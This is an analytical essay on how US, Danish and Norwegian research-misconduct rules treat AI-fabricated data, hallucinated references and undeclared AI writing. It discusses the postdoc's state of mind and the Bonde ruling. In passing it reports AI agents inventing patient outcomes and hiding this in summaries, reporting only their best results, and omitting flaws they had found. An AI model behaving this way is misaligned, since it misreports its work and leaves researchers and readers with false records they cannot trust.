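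The definition also covers omitting data or results, so an agent that runs dozens of nearly identical experiments and reports only the best one seems to fit. Human researchers did this long before AI. Resnik and Hosseini place p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a publishable result, among questionable practices that fall between good conduct and misconduct. Nobody had settled when selective reporting becomes falsification, and agents make the question more pressing because they can run so many analyses so easily.

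Other misleading reports by AI tools may fall outside the definition. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Gemini did not report a flaw it had found in its own analysis of advertising. The data were intact, and the model had run the calculation it described. It left out a reason to doubt the analysis, which is neither data nor a result. A committee could say that the report misrepresented the research, but it would have to read the definition broadly to find that data or results had been changed or omitted.

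### Plagiarism

Part 93 defines plagiarism in terms of another person's ideas or words, and "person" includes corporations, institutions and other legal entities as well as individuals. An AI system is none of these, so pasting in a chatbot's paragraph is not by itself plagiarism under this definition.

The company that runs the chatbot is a person in this sense, so an accuser might argue that the researcher took the company's words, but nobody at the company wrote or chose them. Claiming that the chatbot deserved credit as a co-author doesn't help the accuser either, because authorship disputes are not plagiarism under Part 93. Ankura advises universities to handle these disputes under their authorship policies.

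Language models learn from existing writing and sometimes reproduce it, so AI text can contain somebody else's work. Resnik and Hosseini regard it as a clear case of plagiarism if a tool generates text identical to substantial portions of a published article and the researcher does not cite the article. The words belong to another person even if the researcher never saw the original, though that bears on the researcher's state of mind.

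Disclosing that ChatGPT helped to draft a paper does not prevent plagiarism, because the disclosure gives no credit to the person whose paragraph ChatGPT reproduced. The University of Arizona therefore tells its researchers to cite the original source as well as the AI tool. NIH and ORI staff were less clear in May when they wrote that copying substantial portions of text "using AI tools without disclosure" could be plagiarism. This could mean copying a chatbot's own sentences or using a chatbot to copy a colleague's, and only the second fits the definition of plagiarism.

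ORI expects researchers to find out whether text or ideas they take from an AI tool came from someone else. Searching for a distinctive sentence online can lead to the source of copied text. Ideas are much harder to trace, because a chatbot may suggest an existing hypothesis in fresh words without a source, and the researcher would need to know the literature well to recognise it. According to Ankura, ORI warns that plagiarism detectors may miss copied material in AI-generated proposals, reports and manuscripts.

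Some institutions define plagiarism more broadly than the federal government does. The American Association of Colleges of Osteopathic Medicine's *Policy on Faculty and Preceptor Use of Generative AI in Research* includes a template for colleges that treats pasting in AI-generated text without attribution as plagiarism and research misconduct. A college that adopts it could discipline a researcher for text that took nothing from any human author, even though the same conduct would not support a federal finding of plagiarism.

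### The National Science Foundation's wording

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields outside medicine, has changed its definition of research misconduct. The new definition applies to awards made on or after 8 December 2025, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*. It covers fabrication, falsification or plagiarism whether the researcher acts alone or uses "other persons, entities, or tools", and specifically mentions AI-based tools.

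The change to the NSF definition removes the defence that the machine did it. A researcher on an NSF grant who reports values invented by an AI agent cannot argue that fabrication requires the researcher to have invented them personally. The change adds no fourth offence, and text does not become plagiarism just because an AI tool wrote it. The words "other persons" and "entities" also cover someone who hires a ghostwriter or buys data from a paper mill. The definition applies to the review of proposals as well, so it would cover a reviewer who used a chatbot to plagiarise ideas from a rival's application.

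NSF still treats the individual as the one who commits the misconduct and the tool as only a means, so an AI system cannot be named as the respondent. A finding still requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, so the wording does not make the individual automatically culpable for whatever the tool does.

Part 93 has no equivalent phrase, but the practical difference is probably small. In the May post, NIH and ORI staff wrote that researchers may be committing misconduct if they intentionally, knowingly or recklessly use AI tools in ways that depart from accepted practice, and they listed the NSF notice among their resources. ORI thus reaches by interpretation what NSF states in its definition. A respondent in an NIH case can still try the argument that NSF's definition rules out, but the definition of recklessness makes it unlikely to succeed.

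### Undeclared AI writing

Many journals require authors to declare their use of AI, but some authors do not. The question is whether this omission is misconduct even when nobody has shown that the paper contains false data or plagiarized text.

Bor Luen Tang, a biochemist at the National University of Singapore, argues in *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* that such writing can be falsification. The definition of falsification includes manipulating processes so that the record does not represent the research accurately. Tang reasons that an author who generates a manuscript from a short prompt has manipulated a machine to produce quick results of uncertain accuracy. The paper misrepresents its reliability if the author does not check the text, and its origin if the author does not declare the AI.

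Tang argues that a tool can extend a researcher's thinking or replace it, in response to the comparison of chatbots to calculators, whose use nobody declares. Researchers who use AI to collect and analyse more material than they could alone, and who check the outcome, have acquired the knowledge, but those who delegate the whole task have not.

Tang would require authors who use AI for ideas or analysis to describe that use in the relevant sections of the paper, as they would describe a laboratory method. Authors who say they used it only to polish their English would have to supply the prompts and the original human draft. If it emerged that a chatbot had written the first draft, Tang would treat their statement as a misrepresentation of the research.

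The case for calling undeclared AI use falsification is partly practical. Journals now tend to treat it as a breach of policy, so they may reject the paper without telling the author's university, or let the author add a declaration later. Calling it falsification would make retractions and reports to universities more likely, which Tang hopes would deter authors who turn out papers in bulk. Tang concedes that the idea may sound "extreme or even far-fetched".

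Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*, by contrast, treat undisclosed use of AI to create text for publications, presentations or grant documents as unacceptable, but in most cases not as plagiarism, because the words are not another person's. The university refers allegations of undisclosed use to the sponsor or the researcher's college, which decide whether the researcher broke a sponsor's or publisher's rules. Credible allegations of plagiarism, or of using AI to fabricate or falsify data, go to the office that handles research misconduct. Hallucinated citations in a student's coursework go to the committee that handles academic misconduct.

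Ohio State does not answer Tang directly, since it discusses plagiarism and Tang relies on falsification. But its approach is closer to the federal definition, which concerns whether the research is accurately represented. If a team ran an experiment properly and a chatbot wrote it up correctly, the paper represents the research accurately, however little effort the authors put into the prose. Tang's argument is stronger where AI did part of the research itself, such as the analysis, and the paper hides this, though ORI already accepts that non-disclosure may be evidence of falsification in such cases.

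Tang also argues that an author can falsify research without intending any error. Under the federal rules, that is true only if the author was reckless, and failing to declare a tool does not by itself show indifference to false results. In May, NIH and ORI staff listed papers and applications that AI generated completely and that "may have incorrect, misleading, or copied information", so their description included possible faults in the content as well as the use of AI. A paper written entirely by AI but without those faults does not meet the definition of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

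### The invented case under each definition

The 40 invented outcomes are fabrication because the agent made up the data and the paper reported them as observations of real patients. The paper also claimed that all 200 patients had complete data, which misrepresents what the study collected, so investigators might add falsification. Small changes to the facts would change the answers. The classifications below concern only the act and assume that the postdoc had the necessary state of mind.

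| Change to the case | Likely classification under Part 93 |
|---|---|
| The paper states that 40 outcomes were missing and explains how the agent estimated them | None of the three, although the method may be unsound |
| The agent drops the 40 patients, and the paper presents the other 160 as the whole sample | Falsification, by omitting data |
| A reference in the introduction does not exist | Probably none, but the journal or funder may act |
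| The paper is a systematic review of 200 studies, and 40 of them do not exist | Fabrication |
| The agent copies several paragraphs from another team's article, and the paper cites only the agent | Plagiarism |
| The agent writes an accurate paper, and the postdoc does not declare it | Probably none, but a breach of many journals' rules |

The false reference and the undeclared writing might count as misconduct at a university with a wider definition. Northwestern University's *Research Integrity in the Age of AI*, for example, adds "serious departures from accepted practices" to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. A committee there could treat either as misconduct without deciding whether a reference is data or whether a chatbot's prose falsifies anything. It would have to decide how serious the departure was, and researchers do not yet agree on what counts as accepted practice with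 AI tools.

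## What the researcher must have known or intended

The 40 invented outcomes in the hypothetical case are fabrication, but reporting them was misconduct only if the postdoc acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A researcher who flips and relabels a picture of cells can hardly claim it was an accident. But with an AI agent, false values can reach a paper because a researcher trusted a summary, and the dispute is then mostly about what that researcher knew.

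### From intent to honest error

Part 93 used the words intentionally, knowingly and recklessly for almost 20 years without defining them. The 2024 revision added definitions, which ORI's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) explains to university committees.

| State of mind | Meaning | Can it support a finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Acting "with the aim of carrying out the act" | Yes |
| Knowing | Acting "with awareness of the act" | Yes |
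| Reckless | Acting with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism | Yes |
| Negligent | Not a term in Part 93; ordinarily, failing to take reasonable care | No |
| Honest error | Excluded from misconduct, but undefined | No |

HHS proposed a definition of honest error in 2023 but dropped it after most people who commented on it called it unnecessary. Many mistakes are both honest and negligent. Whether an honest mistake was also negligent matters mainly at universities that punish carelessness under their own rules.

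A finding of research misconduct does not require an intent to deceive. In the case of Christian Kreipke, a brain researcher at Wayne State University, both ORI and Kreipke argued that acting intentionally meant intending to mislead readers. The HHS administrative law judge disagreed and held that intending to use false material was enough. The judge took the definition "with the aim of carrying out the act" from a law dictionary, and the regulation now uses the same words. Read without context, that definition would cover anyone who submits a paper on purpose. "The act" must therefore mean the fabrication, falsification or plagiarism itself, and a postdoc who believes the outcomes are real does not intend to do any of these.

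A committee may find that a respondent acted both intentionally and knowingly, but according to ORI, a finding of recklessness rules out both. The committee therefore has to decide whether the respondent knew that the material was false or knew only that it might be.

ORI lists signs of intentional and knowing misconduct, including manipulated images, falsifications that all support one hypothesis, a motive such as a referee's criticism, and a number or pattern of falsifications that could not be innocent. Some of these signs are weaker evidence when an AI tool made the material. One instruction can produce 40 false values, so the number is little evidence of what the person who gave it knew or intended. An agent that fills gaps by extrapolating from the 160 real outcomes will also tend to produce values that fit the existing trend, whether or not anybody wanted that.

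### What makes a researcher reckless

Evidence of three facts, taken together, may support a finding of recklessness under ORI's guidance:

- The respondent proposed, performed or reviewed research, or reported its results.
- The respondent knew of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.
- The respondent acted with indifference to that risk.

An author can hardly deny having reported research, so most disputes will concern knowledge and indifference. ORI warns committees against inferring either too quickly. A departure from accepted practice does not by itself establish recklessness. Proof that the respondent should have taken more care does not establish it either, "unless the respondent knew there was a risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in the particular circumstances.

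This test is harder for an accuser to meet than the one ORI once argued for. In Kreipke, ORI wanted recklessness to cover a researcher who "knew or should have known" of an increased risk. The judge spoke of a known risk, but also held that using data without validating them amounted to indifference. Barnes, Caron, Dohan and colleagues (2023) built on that ruling in *Defining “recklessness” in research misconduct proceedings*. They suggested that committees ask whether the respondent included false data without verifying them, and whether the respondent took sufficient steps to protect the data's integrity. Neither question is about what the respondent knew, so a committee that relied on them alone today would be applying the wrong test.

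HHS changed its definition of recklessness after commenters asked how to tell careless supervision from reckless supervision. It made the definition specific to research and to a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism so that committees could apply it more easily. The 2005 text still governs older cases, so the date of an allegation can affect the result. In those cases the Kreipke judge's reading may guide the committee, so a respondent who pleads ignorance has good reason to ask the university to agree to use the new text.

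The funder can also matter. Barnes and colleagues quote guidance from NSF's inspector general that treats a person as reckless for taking a risk without thinking or caring, "even if the subject did not fully realize the risk". Under that test, the same conduct could be reckless for a postdoc with an NSF grant but not for one with an NIH grant. Denmark and Sweden go further and accept gross negligence, a serious failure of care, as enough for a finding of misconduct.

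### When ignorance is believable

A researcher who does not know that AI tools invent things cannot be indifferent to the risk that they will. Suppose two postdocs at different universities submit the same false dataset from the same agent. One took a course on checking AI output, and the other's university offers none. The trained postdoc may face a federal finding while the untrained one does not. ORI does not require universities to cover AI in their misconduct policies, so such differences are likely. Requiring knowledge of the risk even gives researchers a small reason to avoid learning about the tools' faults.

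Few researchers will be able to claim they had no idea that AI tools make mistakes. Chatbots commonly display a notice saying so. In May 2026, NIH and ORI staff publicly reminded researchers to review AI-assisted work and confirm its accuracy. The University of Arizona tells its researchers to verify all results, including those from processes that involve generative AI. *AI in research* (Frontiers, 2026) describes AI use in research as the norm, though it adds that the boundaries of acceptable use are still unclear. Unclear boundaries may excuse a researcher who did not know whether to declare a tool, but they are a poor excuse for not knowing that the tool makes things up, which regular users have probably seen it do.

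A committee can infer what a researcher knew without a confession. ORI suggests looking at emails, computer files and their metadata, earlier versions of manuscripts, and interviews. A course certificate would help show what the postdoc knew, and an old chat in which the postdoc complained that the tool had invented a reference would be stronger evidence.

Part 93 allows a committee to infer that a respondent knew because everyone in the same position did, if the evidence makes that more likely than not. Committees could easily overlook that ORI regards it as insufficient to show only that the respondent should have known. American securities law comes close to merging the two standards, because courts there can find recklessness if a danger was known or "so obvious that the actor must have been aware of it". Part 93 contains no such phrase, so obviousness can only be evidence that the respondent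 knew.

It is also unclear which risk the respondent must have known about to be reckless. A researcher may know that chatbots make up references but never suspect that a data-cleaning agent makes up patients' outcomes. ORI's reference to the particular circumstances suggests that knowing in general that software makes mistakes is not enough. But if the researcher had to know that these 40 values were false, recklessness would be the same as knowledge.

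The facts in Kreipke suggest an intermediate standard. Kreipke knew that the laboratory was disorganised, that its record-keeping was poor and that nearly everyone who worked there could open its computers and notebooks. The judge found it reckless to assume that the material was reliable, without finding that Kreipke knew which images were false. By analogy, it should be enough that the postdoc knew agents of this kind sometimes fill gaps with invented values. The relevant knowledge is what the postdoc had when submitting the paper, so the 2026 tests by Lee and colleagues, in which most agent-written papers failed an integrity check, reveal little about what a researcher who submitted a paper in 2025 knew.

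Researchers who know of the risk can still avoid a finding by taking it seriously. In the invented case, one outcome in five was false, so an easy comparison of 20 randomly chosen patients with the original file would have exposed the problem more than 99 times in 100. A postdoc who made that comparison and, by extreme bad luck, found nothing wrong would not have been indifferent to the risk, but anyone who claims this will have trouble explaining why the errors did not show up.

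### Who has to prove what

The university must prove the respondent's state of mind, but a respondent who claims honest error must prove it. When ORI proposed removing the section of the regulation that sets out these burdens, commenters objected and HHS restored it.

The two burdens overlap, because somebody who acted recklessly did not make an honest error. The drafters of the 2005 text wrote that honest error bears on the respondent's state of mind, not on whether the material was fabricated, falsified or plagiarised. Evidence of honest error can therefore establish the defence or weaken the university's case. The Kreipke judge traced this arrangement to a 1987 Supreme Court decision. The Court held that Ohio could require a murder defendant to prove self-defence, provided that the jury also considered the same evidence when deciding whether the state had proved murder.

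Suppose the committee thinks it as likely as not that the postdoc read the log, and nothing else suggests recklessness. The postdoc has not proved honest error, but the university has not proved knowledge, so the committee cannot find misconduct. The respondent's burden of proving honest error has little effect once the committee has all the evidence. It matters more at the start, when someone has to produce evidence of an innocent explanation.

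ORI's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) does not require universities to disprove honest error if there is no evidence of it, but they must consider any evidence there is, whoever supplied it. An agent's log among the files the university secured would count even if the postdoc never mentioned it. The university can also accept the defence as early as the inquiry and close the case, because HHS dropped a proposal to reserve that decision for the investigation.

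In 2012 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the rule "awkwardly crafted" in *Bois v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, because it places the burden of proof on the respondent but then seems to return it to ORI once the respondent produces credible evidence. The court did not need to resolve the point and left it open.

According to the University of Arizona, under ORI's August 2026 guidance on AI, a researcher whose data a generative AI tool has altered bears the burden of proving honest error. But the regulation requires a university to prove state of mind, and it overrides ORI's guidance on honest error and state of mind wherever they conflict. This makes it hard to defend a literal reading of the AI guidance, which could mean that a committee should presume misconduct whenever an AI tool has changed data and the researcher cannot prove honest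 error. HHS has also rejected a similar presumption before. According to Barnes and colleagues, its 2004 proposal would have presumed misconduct when a respondent could not produce adequate records. Commenters objected that researchers may not control those records, and HHS made the absence of records a form of evidence instead.

The better reading is that the researcher must produce evidence that the tool made the change and that the researcher did not notice it. The university must still show that the researcher was at least reckless.

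### Testing a claim of honest error

ORI recommends that committees compare the respondent's practices with those of the field and check whether the research record supports the claimed mistake. They should also ask whether the error was scientifically plausible, whether the respondent took reasonable steps to ensure that the data were accurate, and whether other researchers could easily have made the same error. If there are many errors, they should check whether most of them pushed the data towards the hypothesis. ORI also mentions respondents who readily admit a mistake but don't try to explain how it happened, presumably as a warning sign.

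Philippe Bois, a former postdoc at St. Jude, a children's research centre, made one claim of honest error that failed and another that survived. Bois had published a figure from an experiment that lacked a control, and left out an earlier experiment that contradicted the paper's hypothesis. Bois claimed to have forgotten the earlier experiment, which the court considered closer to a general denial than to evidence. The court accepted the administrative judge's view that publishing without reviewing one's own laboratory notebooks was at least reckless.

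The court reached a different result on a second figure, from another paper. Bois had pointed out that the picture in a graduate student's notebook did not look like the image ORI treated as the original. The administrative judge had not explained why this evidence was insufficient, so the court cancelled Bois's three-year debarment and sent the case back, stressing that it was not exonerating Bois. The parties later reached a settlement that recorded ORI's finding of misconduct.

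A respondent who says only "the agent did it" has as weak a defense as one who says only "I forgot." A postdoc who produces the instructions, the log entry and the summary that omitted that entry has given the committee specific evidence to address. ORI recommends that universities record in their reports how they weighed such evidence, in enough detail for ORI to review it. Bois's notebooks are an imperfect comparison with the log because Bois had run the earlier experiment and once knew its result, whereas the postdoc may never have known what the log contained.

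ORI also asks committees whether the problem was isolated or part of a pattern, which may mean examining the respondent's other papers and grant applications. Frank Sauer, a biochemist at the University of California, Riverside, suggested that saboteurs had manipulated the images in several papers and grant applications. In 2017 an administrative law judge ruled that this was no defence, because Sauer had repeatedly reported the images and a careful author should have noticed the flaws. A respondent who blames software is unlikely to fare better.

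Under the new definition, it is not enough that a problem "should have been apparent", and repetition counts only as evidence of what the respondent knew. A postdoc who innocently used one agent for five papers could end up with five false datasets from a single cause. If a colleague had questioned the first dataset and the postdoc changed nothing, the other four would be much stronger evidence against the postdoc.

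### The postdoc in four versions

Published decisions are of limited help in predicting an outcome. Barnes and colleagues found 33 case summaries on ORI's website in July 2023, and only two rested on recklessness alone. Most of the summaries did not make clear which state of mind ORI had found. ORI usually publishes about ten findings a year, but it had released only two by mid-December 2025, the fewest since at least 2006, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). The following predictions apply the 2024 text to an allegation made in 2026.

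**The postdoc read the log.** An investigation would probably find knowing misconduct, and perhaps intentional misconduct. The postdoc knew that the agent had invented 40 outcomes and still reported complete data. Believing that filling gaps is normal statistics would not help the postdoc much, because the paper did not mention any filled gaps. The argument would be about whether the postdoc read the entry. Metadata may show that someone opened a file, but not that they noticed one line among thousands.

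**The postdoc only skimmed the summary.** The summary did not mention the invented values, so the finding depends largely on whether the postdoc knew that outcomes were missing. A postdoc who had seen 40 blanks and then received a table with none had reason, even without knowing anything about AI, to ask whether the agent had found the real outcomes or made them up. Submitting the paper without asking would probably be reckless. Claiming complete data while knowing that they had been incomplete might even support a finding of knowing falsification. If a colleague had supplied the file and the postdoc had never looked at it, the university would have to rely on what the postdoc knew about AI agents. If the only evidence were that the postdoc had received general warnings, the university would probably conclude that the postdoc was careless and make no finding of misconduct.

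If a colleague had warned the postdoc in writing that the agent fills gaps with invented values, the university could prove that the postdoc knew of the risk in exactly these circumstances. Ignoring the warning would probably be reckless. The case is harder if the postdoc told the agent not to invent data but then checked nothing. The instruction shows some concern, but most papers in the tests by Lee and colleagues failed despite a similar instruction. A committee could reasonably decide either way, depending on whether the postdoc knew that such instructions often fail.

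A postdoc who had never used an AI agent has the best chance of avoiding a finding. Inexperience makes ignorance plausible. A beginner arguably should have been especially careful, but that concerns the postdoc's duty, not what the postdoc knew. Evidence that the postdoc had used chatbots for years or had seen the 40 blanks could remove this advantage. Without such evidence, a federal finding would be unlikely, though the university and the journal could still act. Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, says generative AI may increase unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Some reformers would lower the threshold for a finding to cover cases like this one.

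The supervisor's responsibility depends on different knowledge. In Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* (2024), a former ORI director and two co-authors ask whether senior researchers who fail to train and oversee their staff are indifferent to a known risk. Poor supervision alone would not meet the standard in ORI's later guidance, and Barnes and colleagues write that committees are reluctant to call a senior scientist reckless for failing to act, even when the evidence of poor supervision is strong. The university would need evidence that the supervisor knew of a particular danger, such as an untrained postdoc working alone with an agent, or had heard at a laboratory meeting that 40 outcomes were missing. A supervisor who knew about the missing outcomes and signed a paper reporting complete data could therefore be more culpable than a postdoc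 who had never seen the original file.

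## How Nordic misconduct boards have ruled on AI-generated references

Denmark, Norway and Sweden each have a national body that rules on research misconduct, and all three have dealt with complaints about allegedly nonexistent references. Their rules resemble the American ones, except that gross negligence is enough for a finding of misconduct.

### Gross negligence and questionable research practice

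Unlike ORI, which asks what the respondent knew, a board that applies gross negligence asks how far the respondent fell short of what others could expect. A researcher who had never heard of hallucinated references can therefore still be guilty if a competent colleague would have checked the references.

Danish law sets out the test for misconduct in the most detail. The Research Misconduct Act of 2017 defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that a researcher commits intentionally or through gross negligence. Its drafters modelled the three definitions on the American ones, according to Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's *Afgørelse* (2026), a May 2026 decision by the Danish Board on Research Misconduct that quotes the law and its drafting history. The decision does not concern AI. The board found that a doctoral student had plagiarised other people's text in 39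 places.

Under the Act, fabrication, falsification or plagiarism is not misconduct if it had only minor significance for the research. The drafters gave the example of small, entirely peripheral fabrications that do not affect the work.

Less serious faults may fall into a separate category, questionable research practice, which covers breaches of generally accepted standards of responsible research. It includes reusing one's own text and most disputes over authorship. The national board refers these cases to the researcher's own institution, where a practice committee considers them. In 2025 the board referred five cases and found misconduct in two, according to Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's annual report, *Årsberetning 2025* (2026).

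Federal rules in the US have no such second category and leave these faults to each university's own policies.

### Eight invented references in a grant application

The Danish board decided two cases involving AI in 2025. The first, in February, concerned a research funding application, which Danish law treats as a scientific product, just like an article.

Twenty partners worked on the application, and an outside consultancy was responsible for it. The consultancy wrote the introduction, which contained eight references made up by a generative AI tool. The application did not disclose any use of AI. The accused researchers had not contributed to the introduction and were not expected to, but they had reviewed the whole application before submission, as their internal guidelines required.

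The board noted that chatbots train on large amounts of other people's work and that their tendency to generate false answers must count as a known problem. It held that producing and using fictitious references without disclosure is fabrication, whether in planning, conducting or reporting research. But it cleared the researchers because they had acted neither intentionally nor with gross negligence. It gave weight to the nature and position of the references, how the partners had divided the work, and the consultancy's role.

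The outcome is reasonable for the researchers, who had followed the required procedure, but nobody was held responsible for eight fabricated references in a funding application. The consultancy was not among the accused, and the board did not refer the case as possible questionable practice, as it did with five others. The internal review may also have been poor, since it missed the eight references, but the board judged the researchers and not the guidelines they had followed.

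### The finding against Hans Bonde

In May 2025 the board found misconduct in an AI case for the first time. Its published summary does not name the researcher, but the newspaper *Kristeligt Dagblad* obtained the decision and in August 2026 identified him as Hans Bonde, a sports historian and former professor at the University of Copenhagen.

Bonde had submitted a manuscript to a journal without disclosing that its introduction contained ten fictitious passages with fictitious references, or that he had used AI to generate them. One cited work was attributed to the placeholder name "John Doe". The journal's editor discovered the errors and Bonde withdrew the manuscript, according to University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling* (2026).

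The board held that the references were fabricated data because the word "data" in the Act has a broad meaning. It then concluded that Bonde had constructed the passages and references through at least gross negligence. B.T.'s *Professor brugte fiktive kilder lavet af kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that the decision was unanimous and quotes the board as relying on the character and extent of the ten instances and on Bonde's own position in the case. Because the board found "at least" gross negligence, it did not have to decide whether Bonde had acted intentionally.

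Finally, the board found that the fabrication had more than minor significance. It considered the number and nature of the fabrications and their importance to the article's message. It also reasoned that an introduction influences the design of the research, so the fabrications were not entirely peripheral.

Bonde admitted a mistake, blamed personal pressure and stress, and denied misconduct. Bonde told *Kristeligt Dagblad* that the passages were "absurd" and so "obviously fictional" that they could do no harm, and reported no previous experience of using AI in research. Bonde retired shortly before the ruling, and the University of Copenhagen would not say whether the ruling had consequences for Bonde.

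If the invented references were obvious, as claimed, deliberate deception is unlikely, since a forger would hardly choose John Doe as an author. But if an editor could spot them, so could an author who read the page, and submitting one's own introduction without reading it is close to a textbook example of gross negligence. Bonde's lawyer, Jonas Christoffersen, agrees that Bonde should have spotted the errors and calls the mistake stupid.

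Christoffersen also argues that references so plainly nonsensical could never have survived peer review. That may be true of a reference to John Doe, but it is doubtful for fictitious references in general, since most of those in Zhao and colleagues' sample of preprints remained in the published versions.

### The attempts to reopen the case

Bonde asked the board in September 2025 to reconsider. It refused in November because Bonde had offered no new information. A second request followed in 2026, based on a 36-page opinion that Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a law professor at Copenhagen, wrote unpaid at Bonde's request. By early September 2026, the board had received the second request but had not ruled on it. This request contains no new facts either, but it gives four reasons for thinking the board got the law wrong.

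The first is that a finding of misconduct is so serious that the board needed a firmer basis than it had. The other three are more specific.

One concerns the meaning of "data". Grønved Nielsen argues that data are the material a researcher studies, such as measurements or historical sources, and that the references in Bonde's introduction were only supplementary literature. Thomas Riis, another law professor at Copenhagen and a former chair of its practice committee, disagrees. In University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*, he points out that the Act's drafting history calls for a broad reading that includes all undisclosed construction. This strongly supports the board, but it means that almost anything an author makes up would count as data, and the exception for minor significance would then have to separate the serious cases from the trivial ones.

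Statements from a doctor and a psychologist supported the account that Bonde was in a very difficult personal situation at the time. The board generally gives stress and personal pressure no weight, and it found that Bonde's particular circumstances did not change its conclusion. Christoffersen calls this a fundamental flaw, because nobody can judge how negligent a person was without considering the state that person was in. The board did take some personal facts into account, since it counted Bonde's long experience as a researcher against Bonde. Its practice on excuses is at least consistent, since in the plagiarism case of May 2026 it also gave no weight to the poor guidance that the doctoral student had received, although the head of the doctoral school admitted that some of it had been inadequate.

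The last argument, that the fabrication was minor, looks like the strongest part of Bonde's case. The manuscript was an English adaptation of an article Bonde had already published in Danish. As the board said, an introduction can influence a study's design, but this study was complete before Bonde wrote the manuscript. According to the opinion, the fabrication also did not change the analysis or the conclusions.

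The request compares the ruling with a December 2025 decision on a doctoral thesis with 38 instances of plagiarism. The board accepted that the extent of the plagiarism was not negligible, but held that its significance was minor because it appeared mainly in a background chapter and not in the student's own analysis. It referred the matter to the institution as possible questionable practice. Bonde had ten instances, also in background text, and was found to have committed misconduct.

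Christoffersen thinks plagiarism is the worse offence. It is worse for the person whose words were copied, but invention may be worse for a reader, because a copied account of earlier research can be accurate while an invented one describes work that nobody did. That difference could justify the two outcomes, but the board's summary does not give it as a reason. Grønved Nielsen predicts that a court would set the decision aside. Christoffersen is more cautious and hopes the board will send the case to the university's practice committee instead.

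### Two Norwegian authors and six references

Norwegian law is broader than Danish law on paper. Besides fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, it covers other serious breaches of recognised norms of research ethics, again if committed intentionally or through gross negligence. The facts must also be clearly more likely than not, a higher standard of proof than the American one. Researchers found guilty by an institution can appeal to a national commission, Granskingsutvalget, which on 20 March 2026 decided two appeals about the same references.

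The appellants were a doctoral candidate in health and social care and the candidate's main supervisor, a professor. They were first and second author on two articles. Five references in one article and one in the other did not exist, although they named real researchers in the field. Another college had reported the problem, and the institution's library confirmed it.

The two authors wrote that the errors probably arose while they were revising the articles, reordering the reference list and translating titles. The supervisor also suggested that a language-editing firm might have altered the references. The firm replied that it was careful about changing references and marked all its edits. In the later appeal, the candidate blamed mess, sloppiness and failing memory, and denied using AI.

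Within the institution, the faculty had considered the breach less serious, while the research ethics committee had found both authors guilty of misconduct. The committee thought it clearly probable that AI had produced the references, but said it did not need to establish this because errors on such a scale went beyond ordinary carelessness. It regarded the use of real researchers' names as an aggravating factor.

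The commission reversed the committee's finding. Granskingsutvalget's *Uttalelse i klagesak*, its opinion in the candidate's case (2026/7), distinguishes core from peripheral cases of fabrication. Making up data or information is a core case. Invented details that border on sloppiness and matter little to the knowledge a work offers are peripheral, and may not be serious enough to count as misconduct. The commission said that references in an introduction are not research data as such, though they help readers judge what a study adds.

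The commission therefore asked how much the references had mattered. Invented references in an introduction are clearly fabrication if the text's claims have no basis in real literature or distort what is known. The authors had since replaced four of the six references with real works and removed the other two, which stood beside genuine ones. Only one word of the text had to change. The commission concluded that the fictitious references were closer to carelessness than to making up information. They broke the norms of good citation practice, but not seriously.

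This test protects readers from false claims better than from false evidence. Sentences in an introduction tend to be general, and an author who knows the field can often find a real paper to support them afterwards. That does not show that the author had read the paper when writing the sentence. The commission acknowledged that readers could not trace where the claims came from, and that familiar names might make the claims seem better supported than they were. Under its reasoning, an author whose chatbot happens to be right about the literature fares better than one whose chatbot is wrong, even if neither checked.

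### The candidate, the supervisor and the third author

After ruling out misconduct, the commission did not need to consider the two authors' state of mind. It discussed their negligence anyway and treated them differently.

The candidate was negligent. An author must track references systematically and check the text carefully enough to catch errors like these, however they arose. The candidate had asked for leniency as a trainee with a part-time job outside research and little involvement in the research community. The commission gave this no weight, because the institution teaches citation practice from the bachelor's degree onwards and the same demands apply to everyone who takes up an academic post.

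The supervisor had argued that nobody in academia checks a co-author's references, and reported that the institution's pro-rector for research had admitted never doing so. Granskingsutvalget's *Uttalelse i klagesak* (2026/6) rejects this argument. It relies on the widely used Vancouver recommendations on authorship, under which each author agrees to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Authors who want to divide responsibility differently should keep a record of their agreement.

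The commission found no failure in the supervision itself, because a supervisor does not have to detect every possible error in references that look right. But this supervisor was also a co-author, and the commission held that the two roles together demanded more care than either alone. It found "a certain degree" of negligence. In an earlier case, 2024/31, it had found a supervisor and co-author grossly negligent for missing plagiarism, but it expected less here because the breach was less serious. Having five false references in one article gave the supervisor more chances to notice, but each looked plausible. The commission also credited the supervisor with leading the correction of the articles.

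Nobody accused the first article's third author, a professor at a foreign university. According to the supervisor, the institution's committee finished the case without contacting this person. If every author is accountable for the whole article, as the commission says, the third author owed the same explanation as the others. The commission did not pursue the point because it had only the two appeals to decide.

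The board found no systemic failure at the institution, but recommended training for supervisors who publish with their students and for doctoral candidates who are seldom on campus. It decided against retraction and said the journals should publish corrected versions and remove the old ones from view.

### How the rulings compare

| Case | False material | Was it fabrication? | State of mind | Outcome |
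|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application, Denmark, February 2025 | Eight references in a section that a consultancy wrote | Yes | Neither intent nor gross negligence | No misconduct |
| Bonde, Denmark, May 2025 | Ten passages with references in an unpublished manuscript | Yes, and more than minor | At least gross negligence | Misconduct |
| Doctoral candidate, Norway, March 2026 | Six references in two published articles | At the outer edge, and not serious | Negligence | Breach of citation norms, no misconduct |
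| Supervisor, Norway, March 2026 | The same six references | The same | A certain degree of negligence | Breach of citation norms, no misconduct |

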